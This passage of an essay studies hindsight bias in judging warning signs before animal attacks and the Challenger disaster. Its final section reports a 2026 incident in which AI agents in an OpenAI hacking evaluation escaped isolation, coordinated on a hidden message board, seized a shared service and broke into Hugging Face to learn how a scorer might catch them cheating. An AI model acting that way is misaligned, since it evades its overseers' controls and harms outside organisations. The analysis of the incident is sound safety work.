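SeaWorld's own files show that on the day an orca killed Alexis Martínez in Tenerife, a manager asked whether the company should limit waterwork with adolescent males. It was reasonable to suspect that adolescent males were more dangerous, and he did so before another orca, Tilikum, killed Dawn Brancheau. But Tilikum was about 29 years old and Brancheau was not doing waterwork, so even if SeaWorld had adopted the limit immediately, she would still have been allowed to lie beside him.

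Nine of the 11 attacks Coyne discusses in her article happened at zoos accredited by the Association of Zoos and Aquariums, which accredits fewer than a tenth of US exhibitors. This does not show that accreditation is useless or harmful, because she chose notable attacks, and accredited zoos are probably larger, with more visitors, more keepers and more dangerous animals. A fair comparison would need the number of attacks per hour of keepers' work.

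The hindsight objection is strong against patterns in the details, such as hair, age or time of day. It is much weaker against the overall rate of injury, because counting injuries requires no selection. It also doesn't affect the points about control and profit, which were as true before Brancheau's death as after it. Those points show who could have prevented the death and perhaps why they did not, but not that anyone saw it coming, since SeaWorld had the same control and motive in all the years when no trainer died.

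### Normalisation of deviance

The best-known theory of how institutions overlook danger comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber O-ring had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets on an unusually cold morning. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known since 1981 that hot gas sometimes damaged these rings.

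Vaughan found that when the damage first appeared, the engineers investigated it because the design had not predicted it. They calculated that the joint still had a margin of safety and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle flew again and returned safely. When somewhat worse damage appeared, they compared it with the level they had already accepted and went through the same steps. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. It seemed deviant only to outsiders, since the engineers were following NASA's procedures and documenting what they did.

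She also argued that the warnings did not look like warnings when they arrived:

- Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by flights without any.
- Some were weak. The worst damage before the accident came after a cold launch in January 1985, but it was a single case, and engineers thought such cold unlikely to return.
- Some were routine. During 1985, damage became so frequent that engineers expected it.

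An inquiry that lays all these signals out in order removes the very features that made them hard to read.

Vaughan's account is therefore partly a defence against hindsight bias, but the Challenger case also shows that a real pattern can go unnoticed. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying in the cold. Their evidence looked inconclusive because damage had occurred on a warm flight as well as a cold one. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later included the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The commission had the advantage of knowing that temperature mattered, but anyone could have made the same comparison before the launch, because the undamaged flights were already on record.

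It is less clear that the normalisation of deviance explains attacks by animals. The theory predicts that people depart from a standard, no harm follows, and the standard then loosens. Thad Lacinak recalled that trainers on the slideout once had to keep away from Tilikum's mouth. If SeaWorld did have that rule and let it lapse because nothing happened, normalisation helps to explain why Brancheau was lying where she was. But SeaWorld also tightened its rules after bad incidents, as when it stopped waterwork with the orcas Orkid and Kasatka in 2006. And if the company had always approved of the exercise, there was no deviance to normalise, and the phrase would mean only that a dangerous practice had not yet killed anyone.

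Selection is a further problem. Suppose 90 per cent of zoos that never have a serious attack tolerate some departure from their written rules. Even if all the zoos that had an attack did so too, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1, so finding a tolerated departure after a death would be almost no evidence that it was a warning. The theory is most useful as an alternative to the idea that managers knowingly put their staff's lives in danger. It explains how careful people can go on accepting a risk, but it cannot predict which accepted risks will lead to harm.

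### Liability judged in hindsight

Several experiments have tested whether people judge an institution more harshly for a decision when they know it ended in harm. These experiments are closer to investigations of animal attacks than Fischhoff's were, because participants had to decide whether somebody was legally at fault.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski gave 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording with slides about a drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or debris could lodge under the bridge and cause a flood, which would do $1 million of damage. Hiring an operator to raise the bridge would prevent this for $100,000 a year, so it was worthwhile if the chance of a flood was above 10 per cent a year. This is a version of Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test for negligence, under which a defendant is at fault for not taking a precaution that would have cost less than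 the harm multiplied by its probability.

One group of 25 students acted as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The other 51 acted as jurors and learned that the city had decided against hiring the operator, that a flood had damaged a bakery and that the bakery was suing. Both groups heard equivalent testimony from the same six witnesses. One witness testified that the river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but never to the height of the new bridge.

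| Group | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|
| Committee, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Jurors, after the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Jurors whom the judge also warned about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most jurors found the city negligent for a choice that three-quarters of the committee would have made. The judge's warning, which included a request to think of other ways the events could have turned out, had no detectable effect. The groups were small, and by a standard calculation the true gap between the committee and all the jurors is anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points.

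The gap may have causes other than hindsight bias. A trial, unlike a planning meeting, invites people to assign blame. Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that the committee might have been too optimistic, in which case the jurors' estimates could have been more accurate. That would not make the verdict fair, because negligence depends on what looked reasonable before the accident.

Jurors might also want the injured party to be paid whether or not anyone was careless. In *Must Torts Be Wrongs?*, Sanders, Kugler and colleagues (2014) report four studies of accidents between strangers, which found that, depending on the situation, a substantial percentage of people hold someone liable who was not negligent. Someone who says that a zoo should pay for a keeper's death may hold that view without misjudging what the zoo could have foreseen. This view probably does not explain the Duluth result,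 because the students' opinions on whether the city should pay for flood damage did not differ significantly between the groups. But with so few students, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

A later experiment by Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington found a gap of nearly the same size. According to *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters 1999), knowing the outcome raised the share of mock jurors who found negligence from 29 to 57 per cent. In another group, the defence lawyer ended by asking jurors not to second-guess the defendants, and the share was 37 per cent. It is not clear why a lawyer's appeal should work when a judge's warning had not, and researchers disagree about whether such methods are effective. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin 2022) calls a pre-jury instruction promising, but *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts* (Rachlinski 2000) argued that no known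 strategy restores the view people had before they learned the outcome.

The closest parallel to assessing a dangerous animal is a therapist's assessment of a dangerous patient. In its 1976 *Tarasoff* decision, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines that a patient may be dangerous has a duty to protect the potential victim. In *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, Labine and Labine (1996) had 297 local residents read about therapists treating potentially violent patients. Some learned that the patient had become violent, some that he had not, and some nothing about the outcome. Those who knew of violence rated it as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable, and were more likely to find negligence. In all three versions, the therapist already knew that the patient was potentially dangerous, as SeaWorld knew Tilikum was.

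Peters describes a court case in which the same error may have occurred. A psychiatric patient in Michigan shot his mother when she tried to stop him firing a shotgun in his aunt's house. The only sign of a threat to her was a note from an emergency room visit two years earlier, which recorded that he "keeps threatening his mother for money". The court found that she was a foreseeable victim. Institutions record thousands of such remarks. To judge how well this one predicted violence, the court would have needed to know how many patients with a similar note never hurt their mothers.

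Professionals are vulnerable too, though perhaps less so. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan found in 2016 that knowing the outcome biased judges' assessments of negligence, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. Evidence on psychiatrists is more mixed. In an online survey, 235 psychiatrists reviewed the records of two patients released from a hospital, one potentially suicidal and one potentially violent. Half learned that the patients had later killed themselves or somebody else. That half rated the risk at release higher than the others did, but was not significantly more likely to say that the care had fallen below standard.

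Members of a professional body for forensic psychiatry, whose work includes giving evidence in court, showed no significant hindsight bias in their ratings of risk. They may have resisted hindsight better, but they also rated the risk higher than their colleagues did when they weren't told the outcome, so knowing it had less room to raise their ratings. An experienced investigator of animal attacks might likewise seem unbiased because he already considers every tiger dangerous.

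### Rules that do not depend on foresight

In a negligence case, somebody has to decide afterwards what the defendant should have foreseen. English and American law has long held keepers of wild animals strictly liable instead, which avoids some of the problems of hindsight. Someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable for the harm it does even if he took every possible care, so it does not matter how the tiger behaved beforehand or what the keeper noticed.

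The owner of a domestic animal such as a dog is strictly liable under the traditional rule only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the animal was abnormally dangerous for its kind. Otherwise the victim has to prove negligence. Hindsight can affect how courts apply this rule, because after a mauling neighbours may recall a growl they thought little of at the time. But the rule requires the owner to have known the animal's character, not to have predicted when it would bite, so an earlier bite or a written complaint can settle whether he knew. The law would normally class a chimpanzee such as Travis as wild, so a court would not need to know whether anyone had warned his owner.

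Rachlinski argues that courts in general have adapted to hindsight bias much as pilots and engineers have adapted to their own errors. Pilots use instruments because their senses deceive them in flight, and the designers of those instruments did not need to know much psychology. Civil engineers estimate the support a building needs and multiply it by a safety factor of three to eight to cover errors they cannot identify. Courts, he says, either exclude evidence that nobody could have had beforehand, such as repairs made after an accident, or judge the defendant by a standard that existed before it, such as a safety regulation or professional custom. Requiring a trainer to stay ten feet from an orca works like the safety factor.

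Rachlinski also thinks courts adapt better when they make rules for juries than when judges decide the facts themselves, because people notice biases more easily in others. His example is trust law, where judges decided the facts. English judges once held trustees liable for losses on any investment outside a short approved list, however sensible it had looked at the time. A judge without a jury also decided SeaWorld's challenge to its citation, so by Rachlinski's argument he would have found any hindsight bias of his own harder to notice.

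Russell Korobkin and Thomas Ulen proposed using strict liability more widely as a remedy for hindsight bias. Strict liability for wild animals is far older than research on the bias, so courts cannot have adopted it for that reason. Its usual justification is that a person who keeps a dangerous animal exposes others to an unusual risk, but it has the effect Korobkin and Ulen wanted. Peters, citing Rachlinski, notes that an extreme hindsight bias would turn negligence into something like strict liability anyway.

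Kamin and Rachlinski's figures can illustrate this. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 7 per cent a year and jurors always judge it in hindsight to be over 10 per cent. The city will lose every case, at an average cost of $70,000 a year, but an operator would cost $100,000. The city will sensibly go without an operator and pay for the floods, as it would under strict liability. Money is wasted if the city can satisfy jurors with something cheaper. If $20,000 of extra monitoring persuaded jurors that the city had been careful, the city would buy it even if it prevented almost no floods. Strict liability removes this incentive, because looking careful doesn't reduce what the defendant pays.

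Judging zoos by the custom of their industry, which is closer to what Rachlinski recommended, would be riskier. Working within reach of orcas was the custom at SeaWorld, and a park that profits from contact helps to set the custom. Rachlinski acknowledged that customs can be poor guides where the people at risk have less information or bargaining power, as employees often do. Judge Hand made a similar point in 1932, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new safety devices. A rule works better as a fixed standard if the people who benefit from breaking it did not write it. Even a trade body can write specific rules, though. The Zoological Association of America, a rival to the better-known accrediting association, sorts animals into three classes by how deadly they could be and limits staff and visitor contact according to class.

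Peters warns against correcting only the errors that hurt defendants. Jurors may distrust people who sue, and many victims never get to court, so hindsight bias could offset some unfairness to victims. He would first try fairer procedures, such as having jurors decide whether the defendant was at fault before they hear how badly the victim was hurt. That would do little in a case like Brancheau's, where everyone knows from the start that the victim died.

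Strict liability determines who pays, but not whether anyone should have known better or what a zoo should change. In the United States it seldom helps handlers, because workers' compensation, which also pays without proof of fault, usually replaces an employee's right to sue her employer.

### Sarah McClay

On 24 May 2013, a Sumatran tiger named Padang killed Sarah McClay, a 24-year-old keeper, at South Lakes Wild Animal Park in Cumbria, England. Some people initially suggested that she had broken procedure by entering the tigers' space, but the account changed as investigators examined the building.

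The tiger house had a light den and a dark den, with an enclosure outside. Two sliding gates were open that day so that Padang and a female, Alisha, could move between them. A lockable, self-closing door was supposed to separate the animals from the keepers' corridor. According to the safety magazine SHP, the inquest heard that a bolt at the top of the dark den's door was defective. In September 2014, the inquest jury found that Padang had gone through the two open gates and then through an open door into the corridor. McClay had not entered the tigers' area.

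In June 2016, the company that ran the zoo pleaded guilty at Preston Crown Court to failing to ensure the safety of its employees. STV News' *Zoo fined £225,000 after Scots keeper killed by tiger* quotes the judge, Mr Justice Turner, as saying that the failure of the door-closing mechanism was a "substantially contributory cause". (The headline misstates the fine for her death, which was £255,000.) He added that the result "was as tragic as it was foreseeable". The zoo had also had earlier incidents, according to *Zoo fined 297 500 for safety failings*, a summary by the law firm CMS. How relevant they are depends on whether they involved barriers between dangerous animals and keepers.

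The word "foreseeable" is largely justified here, though readers ought to be suspicious of it after a death. Nobody had to predict what Padang would do on 24 May or interpret his behaviour. The zoo had installed a self-closing door because it already knew what a tiger might do to a keeper in that corridor. A door that fails to close is defective whatever the tiger is doing, and someone can find the defect by testing the door.

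Hindsight could still have made the defect look easier to spot than it was. The institution would have been neglectful if the bolt had been loose for months, but only unlucky if it failed that morning. Investigators can fairly use the attack as evidence on part of this question. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, argues that legal writers have not adequately distinguished hindsight bias from the rational use of an outcome to judge what someone else believed. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, discusses police officers who shoot someone they say was reaching for a weapon. Most courts exclude evidence that the person turned out to be unarmed, although it makes it somewhat less likely that the officer saw what he claims. Similarly, if the bolt was defective when investigators examined it, it was probably defective before the tiger came through, unless the attack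 or the rescue damaged it. Only maintenance records or colleagues' testimony could show how long it had been defective.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to protect staff as far as is reasonably practicable. An employer that exposes staff to a risk has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, and it can be convicted even if nobody is injured. HuffPost UK's *South Lakes Safari Zoo Fined £255,000 After Keeper Sarah McClay Mauled* reports that the company admitted failures "on or before" the day McClay died. A guilty plea is good but imperfect evidence of fault, because defendants receive a lower sentence for pleading guilty.

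The outcome affected the penalty, at least in part because English sentencing guidelines explicitly allow a larger fine when a breach was a significant cause of actual harm. The company was also sentenced for a July 2014 accident in which a keeper fell from a ladder while preparing to feed big cats and broke a collarbone. The fine for that offence was £42,500, a sixth of the fine for McClay's death, and costs came to another £150,000. The two breaches carried different risks, so the fines alone don't show how much of the difference came from the death. If Padang had stayed in his den that day, the same offence with the same door could have brought a smaller fine or no prosecution.

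David Gill, the founder and sole director of the company, was not convicted. McClay's mother, Fiona, told The Herald that the fine was fair and that the family would sue the zoo. The Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species liable for the harm it does without proof of fault, and does not treat employees as having accepted the risks of their job. In principle, the family could have brought a claim without showing that anyone at the zoo should have known about the bolt.

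## How to test whether a sign could have been read

An investigator can test the claim that an animal's behaviour gave a warning, even though she can't check its mood directly as she could check a door bolt. She can take film of the session, cut it before the attack, mix it with film of uneventful days and ask people who don't know which is which to pick out the session that ended in an attack. Radiologists already review missed cancers in much this way.

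### How radiologists review missed cancers

Some women are diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of a screening X-ray that radiologists passed as normal. Reviewers then check whether the cancer was visible on the earlier film. According to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, up to half of cancers can show findings on earlier films, but these range from minor marks that look harmless to tumours that somebody plainly missed.

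In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues gave three experienced radiologists 242 films from women in a Swiss screening programme who were later diagnosed with cancer, mixed with 90 normal films. Each radiologist worked alone, without knowing where any tumour had appeared. The three then discussed the suspicious films and decided which women they would have sent for further tests. Although they were looking for cancer, they would have done so in 37 (31 per cent) of the 119 cancer cases that the study analysed in full.

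The blinding was only partial. Nearly three-quarters of the films came from women with cancer, whereas fewer than 2 in 1,000 women in the programme had a missed cancer of this kind, and a radiologist who suspects that a set contains many cancers will look harder. The reviewers may have done so, as they discussed 54 per cent of the 119 films, while the programme's own readers had discussed 26 per cent of them at the original screening. Using three readers instead of two probably explains some of the gap.

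Those original discussions are useful evidence because they took place before anyone knew the outcome. The programme usually discusses about 10 per cent of its cases, so a film was about 2.6 times as likely to prompt a discussion if the woman turned out to have a missed cancer. The readers had noticed something, but it was a weak sign of cancer.

In a pilot study described in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, reviewers who knew they were looking at missed cancers classed some of them as visible more often than reviewers who came across the films unannounced in their routine work.

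Reviewers can also work in two stages. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, five radiologists first scored 110 earlier examinations blind. All five saw nothing in 53 of them, and the team classed these as true negatives without looking again. They then discussed the other 57 while looking at the later diagnostic images. An animal investigator could likewise have reviewers judge the film before telling them how it ended, because they cannot forget the ending once they know it.

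### A procedure for animal attacks

Tilikum's attack on Dawn Brancheau is a good example to plan around, because the government's exhibits included training records and video from before he seized her. An investigator would proceed as follows:

1. Gather only records that people made before the attack, and film that stops before it begins. This excludes witness statements and any report on the attack itself.
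2. Draw uneventful sessions with the same animal at random, matching the exercise, the pool and if possible the trainer. For Tilikum, these would be other occasions when a trainer lay on the slideout beside him. Somebody who will not rate the clips should draw them, since a person who chooses by hand may pick the calmest days.
3. Cut every clip at the same point in the exercise. The visitor's video shown at the SeaWorld hearing already stops just before the attack, but an abrupt stop would give the session away unless the ordinary clips ended in the same place.
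4. Show the clips in random order to experienced handlers, each working alone. Ask how dangerous the animal looks and whether they would carry on, step back or end the session. Do not tell them how many of the clips come from attacks.
5. Calculate the hit rate from the attack clips that the handlers flagged and the false-alarm rate from the ordinary clips that they flagged.
6. Work out what the sign would have justified. If the handlers would have ended 30 of 300 ordinary sessions, a trainer who followed the sign would have cut short one session in ten. If they would only have stepped back, and in only 3 of the 300, the precaution would have been cheap enough to expect of her.

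The main difficulty is that most orca trainers would recognise Brancheau and know how the session ended. The investigator could obscure the trainers in every clip, or recruit handlers who work with other species. Those handlers wouldn't know what was normal for Tilikum, so they should first watch a few hours of film of him on ordinary days.

Film may not show what the orca was doing under the surface, and it can't reproduce what the trainer felt through her hand on his skin. Raters, unlike the trainer, can replay the moment, so each clip should run once at normal speed. To measure how much warning a sign gave, the investigator could prepare versions that stop 30, ten and three seconds before the attack and show each rater only one. A sign that raters notice only in the three-second version would have been little use to a trainer lying in shallow water.

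The investigator should also avoid watching the full film before she chooses the clips, because replaying events continuously up to the outcome can increase hindsight bias. Motavalli and Nestel (2016) discuss this problem in *Complexity in simulation-based education*, in the context of medical training where students act out an emergency and then watch themselves on video. They suggest pausing the exercise, or ending it, before anything decisive happens.

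### How many sessions it takes

Even if the handlers see no sign in any of the ordinary clips, the sign might appear on ordinary days that the investigator did not sample. If it appears in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance of not seeing it in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that leaves a 5 per cent chance of seeing nothing is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

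A sign that is absent from 300 uneventful sessions could therefore appear in up to 1 per cent of all uneventful sessions. That is the false-alarm rate in the earlier worked example, where only about 1 in 1,500 appearances of the sign preceded an attack. The rate had to be about 1 in 16,500 for 1 appearance in 10 to precede an attack, and showing a rate that low would take about 49,000 such sessions in which the sign never appeared.

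The table shows how long it would take to collect enough sessions with one orca, counting only the two to seven shows a day mentioned in the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's decision.

| What the investigator wants to show | What she would have to observe | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The sign appears in under 1% of ordinary shows | 300 shows without it | 6 weeks to 5 months |
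| It appears in under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 shows without it | 1 to 4 years |
| It appears in under 1 in 16,500 | 49,000 shows without it | 19 to 67 years |
| It precedes at least 90% of attacks | 29 attacks, all with the sign | About 53 years, at the rate of 12 injuries in 22 years across all SeaWorld's parks |

The investigator could reach 49,000 sessions sooner by pooling animals. On the totals that SeaWorld's Chuck Tompkins used, 20 orcas with ten sessions a day each would produce that many in about eight months. But a head turn that signals trouble in one orca may be a habit in another, and pooling hides the difference.

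The rule also needs independent events with a constant probability, as the textbook *Statistics for Business* points out. Sessions with one orca in the same month are not independent, since an illness or a quarrel with another orca could affect all of them. If 300 sessions came from 30 days and the orca's mood lasted all day, the sample would give little more information than 30 independent sessions, and the upper limit would be nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent. The investigator should therefore spread her sample over several years.

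The last row of the table uses the same reasoning in reverse. If a sign precedes every one of *n* attacks, its hit rate is probably at least 1 − 3/*n*, as *Rule of three and the Chebyshev inequality* (2023) explains. This approximation fails when *n* is very small, but the exact calculation is simple. If the sign preceded a single attack, its true hit rate could be as low as 5 per cent. If it preceded all 12 of the injuries in Tompkins's count, the lower limit would be 78 per cent. Hardly any animal attacks enough people for anyone to establish a sign's hit rate for that animal alone.

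An investigator with only one attack to study can still test whether that session looks unusual to people who don't know how it ended. Suppose a panel ranks 300 clips by how dangerous the animal looks and puts the attack clip in the top three. Luck alone would put it there only 1 time in 100, so this would be good evidence that something was visible. It wouldn't show that the next attack will look the same. Even if ten handlers agree about the clip, they are judging only one attack, so their agreement shows that the sign was easy to see but not that it usually comes before an attack.

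### When the reviewers already know the ending

Most investigators can't be blind to the outcome, because they learn of the death before they start work. Of the remedies psychologists have tried for people in this position, the best supported is to have them explain how things could have gone differently.

In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history and asked them to estimate the probability of each of three diagnoses. They told some participants that one diagnosis was correct. Some of these participants also had to give a reason why each of the three might be true. Roese and Vohs report that giving reasons reduced the bias but did not remove it, despite the paper's title.

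To use the method, an investigator could write down why Brancheau's session might have ended with Tilikum rolling over as usual, why it might have ended with him swimming off, and why it ended as it did. She should stop at two or three alternatives, because people who have to produce ten find it hard and may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

The kind of alternative an investigator considers also matters. According to Roese and Vohs, imagining a different outcome tends to weaken the bias, while imagining a change that would have prevented the real outcome can strengthen it by supplying a satisfying cause. "She would have lived if she had pinned up her hair" is the second kind. Although it sounds open-minded, it may make the death seem more predictable than it was.

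*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reports an experiment in which 90 participants, recruited from psychology courses, read short scenarios with two possible outcomes, such as whether a chemical would strengthen or weaken a hurricane. When the page stated the real outcome, participants gave it an average probability of 58.85 per cent, although the instructions told them to answer as if they didn't know it. They then saw the same scenario with the outcome deleted and were asked to try not to use what they had just read. Their average fell to 49.22 per cent, close to the 49.83 per cent given by participants who had never known the outcome.

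This result is compatible with the mock trial about the Duluth flood, in which a judge's warning about hindsight made no difference. A warning made little difference here either, since participants had read an explanation of the bias and still showed it while the outcome was on the page. Their answers changed when the outcome was removed and they were asked again. Salmen and colleagues think people take a prominently displayed outcome as a hint to use it. If so, an investigator should prepare and work from a version of the file without the ending, even though she remembers how it ended.

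She should also do this before writing any conclusions. When 64 of the participants answered the same questions two weeks later, they stayed close to their last answers. Those who had last answered with the outcome deleted gave 54 per cent, and those who had last answered with it on the page gave 63 per cent.

The participants may not have recovered their earlier point of view. With two possible outcomes, people also say 50 per cent when they have no idea, so a fall from 59 to 49 could mean that they had set the outcome aside, or just that they moved towards the middle when asked to think again. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* raises a similar doubt about asking people to consider alternatives, which may work because people split the difference between two possibilities. In these scenarios, an answer near the middle happened to be right. For an orca session,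 where the chance of an injury was about 1 in 133,000, an investigator who moved from "almost certain" to "fifty-fifty" would still give a far too high estimate.

Neither experiment shows that either method works in a real inquiry. The neuropsychologists and students judged written cases in which nothing depended on their answers. An investigator may have known about a death for months, seen photographs of the body and spoken to the family, and lawyers will attack her findings. Even in medicine, there is limited evidence that considering alternatives improves clinical reasoning, according to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*. The methods take little effort and are probably worth using, but hiding the outcome from the raters is safer than asking them to ignore it.

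Experienced raters need this protection too. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham pooled earlier studies and found less hindsight bias among experts, but Guilbault and colleagues, who used more studies and a stricter definition of an expert, found no relation between expertise and bias.

### Reviews and logs at animal parks

As far as the published evidence shows, SeaWorld had neither a blind review nor a log of ordinary days. According to PETA's *SeaWorld at Fault in Trainer’s Death*, the company had never asked an independent third party to review its incidents or safety procedures. PETA was campaigning against SeaWorld, and its claim describes the company at about the time of the ruling, so it may not hold now.

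OSHA advised reviewing video at Palm Beach Zoo, which is close to keeping a log, but the aim was to check on the keepers, not to record the tigers' behaviour. Other parks may well record ordinary behaviour without outsiders knowing.

A log would be much easier to use than film recovered after a death. As soon as each session ended, trainers could tick which of SeaWorld's ten precursors they saw, and a spotter could fill in a separate sheet. Comparing the sheets would show how often two people saw the same thing. Nobody would need to hide how the sessions ended, because nearly every session would end well and the trainers would be describing ordinary behaviour. Managers would have to promise not to use the sheets against trainers, because a trainer who ticked "avoided eye contact" and carried on would have recorded evidence against herself if the orca attacked the next day.

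### If a barrier would do instead

The practical objection to testing signs is that a trainer behind a barrier doesn't need to read the animal. For shows, this is right, since no log could have made lying beside Tilikum as safe as standing ten feet away. A park that spent 19 years testing a sign while trainers stayed within reach would be putting them at risk to collect data.

The objection is weaker for medical care. When SeaWorld suspended water contact after Brancheau's death, it made an exception for husbandry, its term for feeding and medical work. This included flushing the orcas' teeth every day and collecting urine samples. Vets and trainers can do only some of this work through a gate or from behind a rail. Welsch's ruling did not cover work outside the shows, which took up much more of the trainers' day than the one to three and a half hours of contact during performances.

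Some safety training also needs contact. SeaWorld taught its orcas to ignore people in the water, starting with a trainer on dry ground and working up to one swimming in the middle of the pool. It also rehearsed calling Tilikum away from a person, which gave a trainer who fell in some chance of getting out. If a park stops all such training, its orcas will get no practice at leaving someone who falls in.

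A sign with many false alarms can still be useful when trainers flush an orca's teeth, because postponing a flush does almost no harm. A daily log would reach 300 sessions in ten months. If the orca pulled away from the trainer in three of them, a rule to stop whenever it did so would interrupt the work about once every three months.

Adding a barrier after a handler's death also doesn't show what she could have seen. Her family and colleagues may still have to answer a claim that she ignored the signs. A blind comparison is a fairer way to judge that claim than the opinion of someone who has seen the attack on film.

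## AI warning shots

A marine park that wanted to test a warning sign would have to start logging ordinary days. Companies that develop AI systems already log much of what their systems do, so the same test should be easier to apply to them. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of outside organisations, and people began to call the incidents warning shots. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

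### Two claims in one phrase

A warning shot is an AI incident, short of catastrophe, that people take as evidence of a worse one to come. Somebody fires a literal warning shot to make somebody else stop, but nobody sends an AI incident as a signal, so whether it is a warning depends on what it is evidence of and who takes notice.

Writers differ on how bad an incident has to be to count as a warning shot. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses warning shots mainly in terms of weaker systems that seek power nobody meant them to have. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) uses the term for disasters that stop short of threatening human existence. OpenAI applied it to a break-in that did limited damage. The company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode evidence that, without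 proper safeguards, agents can now get round technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

People who call an incident a warning shot usually claim both that it foretells something worse and that others will recognise this in time to act. Either claim can be true without the other. A Connecticut biologist correctly warned that the chimpanzee Travis was an accident waiting to happen, but her department left him where he was. People can also respond firmly to an incident that foretold nothing. OpenAI's own wording is more modest than either claim. It describes a known hazard, based on what agents can already do, so people can accept it without predicting a catastrophe.

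### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to show their full ability. The agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another, but they escaped this isolation. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, 1,206 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and over 700 took part in the attack.

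The agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed they were stealing the answers. She found that they already had a way of producing answers, and that most of them attacked to learn how the automatic scorer might catch them cheating. According to OpenAI, its scorer did not make the check they were guarding against, so the attack gained them nothing.

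The company's blog post and OpenAI's longer technical report show who knew what before the breach and just after it:

| Date | What was visible | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving one another notes and reaching the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn how significant this was |
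| 27 June | An automated alert led to the agents' message board | On-call responders | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared service, which had then failed | The incident response team | They took it offline, closed the routes they had found and let tests resume on 7 July |
| 16 July | An autonomous AI system had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then the public | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
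| 19–20 July | A new alert led to agents inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff | They began stopping the tests, informed Hugging Face and, on 21 July, announced OpenAI's role |

The alert on 27 June most resembles a missed precursor. The agents were taking a hacking test, so some odd network activity was expected, and responders may have seen similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. To judge the responders' decision, an investigator would need to know how many such alerts there were in May and June. Without that number, the criticism that they should have seen the attack coming may reflect hindsight bias.

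The message board, by contrast, broke the conditions of the test whatever happened next, because agents that were supposed to be isolated were using it to pass one another information. The unlocked tiger door at Topeka similarly broke the rules before the tiger came through it. Someone could have objected to the message board without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This understates the signals, since an internal team had noticed the behaviour in May and responders had traced it in June. Hindsight added the knowledge of where the behaviour would lead.

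Cris Thomas, a security advocate at the software company Semgrep, told Muncaster that humans had decided it was safe to carry on "after the warning signs started flashing". People did make that decision, but the signs probably seemed much clearer in August than they had on 27 June, and different people saw different signs. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the company sound like a single observer, but the article distinguishes the team that saw the board in May from the on-call staff who dealt with the alert in June.

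The general hazard was public knowledge by then. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents inside those companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. This was a forecast about a practice, with no date or target, like the California inspector's remark that an orca would eventually kill a SeaWorld trainer.

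People called the breach a warning soon after it became public. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the BBC in July that it was a wake-up call for the industry, according to Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*. OpenAI used the term "warning shot" on 26 August, and Obsolete's *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know* describes the breach as the clearest-cut case so far. All of them already knew that agents had attacked another company, whereas the staff who saw the same agents' behaviour in May and June treated it as a problem with a test or a shared service.

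### Other organisations

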